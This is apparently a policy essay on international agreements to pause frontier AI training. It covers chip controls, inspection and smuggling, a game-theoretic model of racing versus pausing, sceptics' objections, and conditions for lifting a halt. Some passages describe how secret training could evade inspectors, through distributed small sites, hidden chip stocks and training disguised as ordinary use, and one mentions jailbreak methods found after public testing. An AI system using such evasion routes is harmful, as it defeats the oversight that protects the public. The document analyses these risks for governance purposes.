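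These bottlenecks would make it hard to build a secret factory. They would do less to control an existing one, because the same printing machine can make either kind of chip. Inspectors would have to watch what each factory produces, and the three researchers accept that this monitoring would need to be strict. Much of it would happen in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

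Millions of chips that can train models would still exist. Governments would register them, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Fithian expects most owners to be easy to find because businesses declare expensive equipment to reduce their taxes.

Paperwork is less reliable for tracking chips when someone wants to hide them. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that a Californian businessman was arrested on 1 October 2026, accused of using false documents to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Smugglers reportedly moved about $1 billion of Nvidia chips to restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At the H100 price in the draft treaty, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips.

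Whether 32,000 chips is a lot depends on the design of the halt. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months to train Astra, according to Fithian, and those chips were probably faster than H100s. The hardwired pause could therefore survive some smuggling, at least at first. But the 2025 draft requires governments to find every cluster of more than 16 chips, and 32,000 chips would fill 2,000 clusters of 16.

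A hidden stock of chips would matter more as the pause went on, because better training methods would let anyone breaking the pause do more with it. The three researchers think a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They don't propose a general ban on research into such methods, which makes their plan easier to accept but probably shortens how long the pause can last.

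The hardwired pause could also turn companies that own approved models into protected monopolists, as its authors acknowledge. Engineers could not retrain an etched model to correct a dangerous flaw, although they could put filters around it. Safety researchers would lose access to newer models, which some of them think they need. The plan would partly address this through "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared work.

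*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would leave chips able to train AI models but fit them with controls. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a regularly renewed licence, or be blocked from connecting to too many others. Regulators would also keep a worldwide register of chips and make sellers check their customers' identities. A government could restart training much sooner under this plan than after a hardwired pause, because chips capable of training would still exist. That would be useful if the danger proved exaggerated, but it would also help a government that decided to break the agreement.

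### What inspectors could and could not detect

Both designs depend on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things that verification might cover, from the size of a training run to the safety tests a developer carried out. Some are much easier to check than others.

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it occupies a large data centre for months. A government that wanted to train a model well beyond Astra would have to convince the world for that whole time that a huge number of chips were only running existing models for customers.

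Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips inside a known building were doing. They would probably need continuing physical access, since tools that let a chip report its own activity are not yet ready. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because most of the work consists of a model attempting tasks, with updates to its weights in between. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, identify ways governments could, within about a year, begin checking where chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. Checking for prohibited use matters most for a halt and is probably the most difficult.

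Chip inspections would reveal little about some ways of improving AI. A small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect. Developers could also spread a large run across many small sites, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing better ways to do this. It warns that governments may completely lose the ability to restrain AI as these methods improve and chips spread to more countries.

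Extra computation during use could also weaken a limit on training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24, the ceiling in the draft treaty, if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The hardwired pause might encourage this, because it would fill data centres with chips designed for efficient inference. Approved models running on those chips could also look for better training methods for use after the pause.

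Human inspectors can detect research that chip counts miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they could look around freely and read staff messages and work logs. Such inspections need no new technology and would make it much harder for a known laboratory to assign a team to forbidden work, but they would not reveal a laboratory that a government had kept secret. Companies would also strongly object. Anthropic limits what even METR's embedded evaluators may see, and these inspectors would include employees of a rival state.

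Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country will keep to a pause only while it would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other side. That time shrinks if chip stocks keep growing. If a country's stock of training chips quadruples, the same share of them can complete the same secret training run in a quarter of the time. The paper applies this test to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

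The hardwired pause has the advantage that a secret training run would take longer as old training chips retired, unless training methods improved even faster. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, after which anyone trying to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of today's models. Inference-only chips could keep many of those benefits and still make cheating slow.

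### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Even perfect inspectors would not help if every government preferred to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to work out when a government would not prefer to race.

In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, because it continues to develop the technology, slowly and with maximum care. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. The chance of losing control is 15% for a winner that raced and zero for one that paused.

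Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning. How much it improves depends on σ, a measure of how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. Write *r* for the 15% risk and *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *L* − 1.

If the rival races, a state should pause only when

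*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*) × *W* / *r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1.

If two states are equally capable, *L* is 0.5, and if the loser gets nothing, *W* is 1. With σ at 0.2, the threshold is 0.76 under the first condition and 2.16 under the second. A state should therefore join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least about three-quarters as bad as winning would be good, but pause alone only if it thinks losing control would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good.

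Between the two thresholds, the best choice depends on the rival. If *C* is 1.5, the expected payoffs to a state are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| **State races** | 0.42 | 0.20 |

As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so they have reason to agree to pause if each can check that the other is complying.

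A mutual pause is harder to agree on when the states are unequal. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. With the same figures as before, the stronger state should join a mutual pause however small *C* is, because it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state should join only if *C* is at least about 1.6, because racing gives it a chance to catch up.

This result assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If researchers learned only enough to reduce the risk from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same head start as before, the first threshold for equal states would rise from 0.76 to about 3.7. If pausing left the risk at 15%, no value of *C* would make it worthwhile. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause that teaches researchers nothing even makes things worse if compute does not grow, because people live with the dangers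 of the current models for longer.

Whether a measure produces safety knowledge, the first of the two original questions, therefore matters for diplomacy too. A government has much less reason to agree to a halt if it expects scientists to learn little during it.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the model also leaves out a good deal. It treats each country as a single rational player that chooses only once, although a president may care more about the next election. In practice, *C* is whatever leaders believe it to be, which may be far from its true value. The researchers argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, and cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the new AI safety institutes. Some of that evidence is out of date, since Biden's order has been revoked.

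### The sceptics' case

President Trump's statements suggest that he puts *C* very low. In September 2026 he dismissed the dangers, said that existing law already punished companies for harmful products, and insisted that America had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Chinese statements, such as the Global Times' attack on Amodei's plan, were no more encouraging. Sceptics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had already argued that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

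Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, but it might take longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not copy and learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The article concludes that moderate limits would shrink the American lead without necessarily ending it. This supports a slowdown better than a ten-year halt, during which China could catch up even without American work to copy.

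Sceptics can also cite nuclear history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and is generally considered a success because few countries have built nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would have failed.

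They accept the comparison and conclude that their agreement has to be stricter. The hardwired pause paper reads the same history more hopefully, as a sign that rivals can keep a useful agreement for decades. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how bad a single failure would be. Someone who thinks AI's main dangers are large but survivable could value a halt even if a few countries eventually broke it.

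In an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that a halt could hold even that well. Cheap drones spread across Ukraine's battlefields faster than any treaty could regulate them, and he argues that nobody can uninvent knowledge once it has spread. He would rather control the most dangerous uses of AI. He is right about knowledge, but both designs try to control chips, which are much harder to copy.

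Agreements can also collapse for political reasons even when their technical design is sound. *AI Breakout Time* offers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model because it aimed to lengthen the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb. The essay attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to this aim. That explanation supports the technical design, but a country deciding whether to give up its training chips for ten years would also want to know whether the next American president would keep the agreement, since the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

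### How a halt would end

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The article notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier. Jungpil Hahn, who studies information systems at the National University of Singapore, objected that Anthropic's proposal had no exit conditions. Without them, companies could not tell what they had to achieve before resuming work, including rivals that suspected the pause was meant to protect Anthropic's lead.

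Finke (2026) tries to fill this gap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. None of the eight comparable weapons and environmental agreements Finke reviewed spelled out what would have to be achieved before it ended. Their terms on ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early. Several arms treaties, for instance, let a member withdraw after "extraordinary events" if it gives a few months' notice.

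According to Finke, a good condition should track the real level of danger, be easy to check, leave countries some control over their own affairs, and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A date, for example, is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. The following conditions come from Finke and the 2025 draft.

| Condition for lifting a halt | Type | Who would judge it | What could go wrong |
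|---|---|---|---|
| Years of success in solving alignment problems, and agreement that the methods work | Technical | A council of experts | The experts may never agree |
| A capable model that resists a set amount of attack | Technical | Independent testers | Later attackers may succeed |
| Few harmful incidents involving AI | Partly technical | Whoever keeps the count | Weaker models reveal little about stronger ones, and somebody could cause incidents deliberately |
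| Controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems | Both | Inspectors and governments | Controls that work on current models may fail on new ones |
| Plans for unemployment and concentrated power | Political | Each government | Governments may disagree about what is enough |
| One global project, under international supervision, to develop advanced AI | Political | The member countries | A country that has to take part could block it |
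| A fixed date | Political | Nobody needs to | The danger may be as great as before, and companies may prepare to sprint |

Even the technical conditions are hard to state precisely. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours on a protected model without finding one method that worked in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that lifted restrictions based on the first result would have done so too soon.

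Finke therefore recommends putting off the decision. The halt would last five years, during which a new international organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on these conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. Any country could leave with four months' notice if an outsider threatened to catch up, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct.

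This gives experts an important role but sensibly lets governments decide how much danger to accept. However, governments could reject good conditions for commercial or military reasons, and the halt might then end even though nobody had met any technical condition.

The opposite danger is that a temporary halt becomes permanent. Matthew Barnett's worry about this in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* applies more strongly to the 2025 draft than to Finke's plan. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the ceiling permanently, so either could keep it in place even if most scientists thought it was safe to continue development. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades, and some of their conditions are vague enough for a reluctant government to claim they are still unmet.

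Some people would also gain from keeping a halt in place. A company selling an approved model would face no competition from better models until training resumed, and after ten years it would have plenty of money for lobbying. Inspectors would have jobs to protect. Finke warns that opponents of lifting the restrictions might spend heavily to keep them even after AI could be developed safely.

Ending a hardwired pause would take time because of the equipment. By the tenth year, most training chips would be gone and factories would be making something else. Governments that agreed to resume would have to wait for new chips, and each would want to know that its rival was not getting them first. They could shorten the wait by keeping more training chips in the scientific preserves, but a government that decided to break the agreement would seize those same chips.
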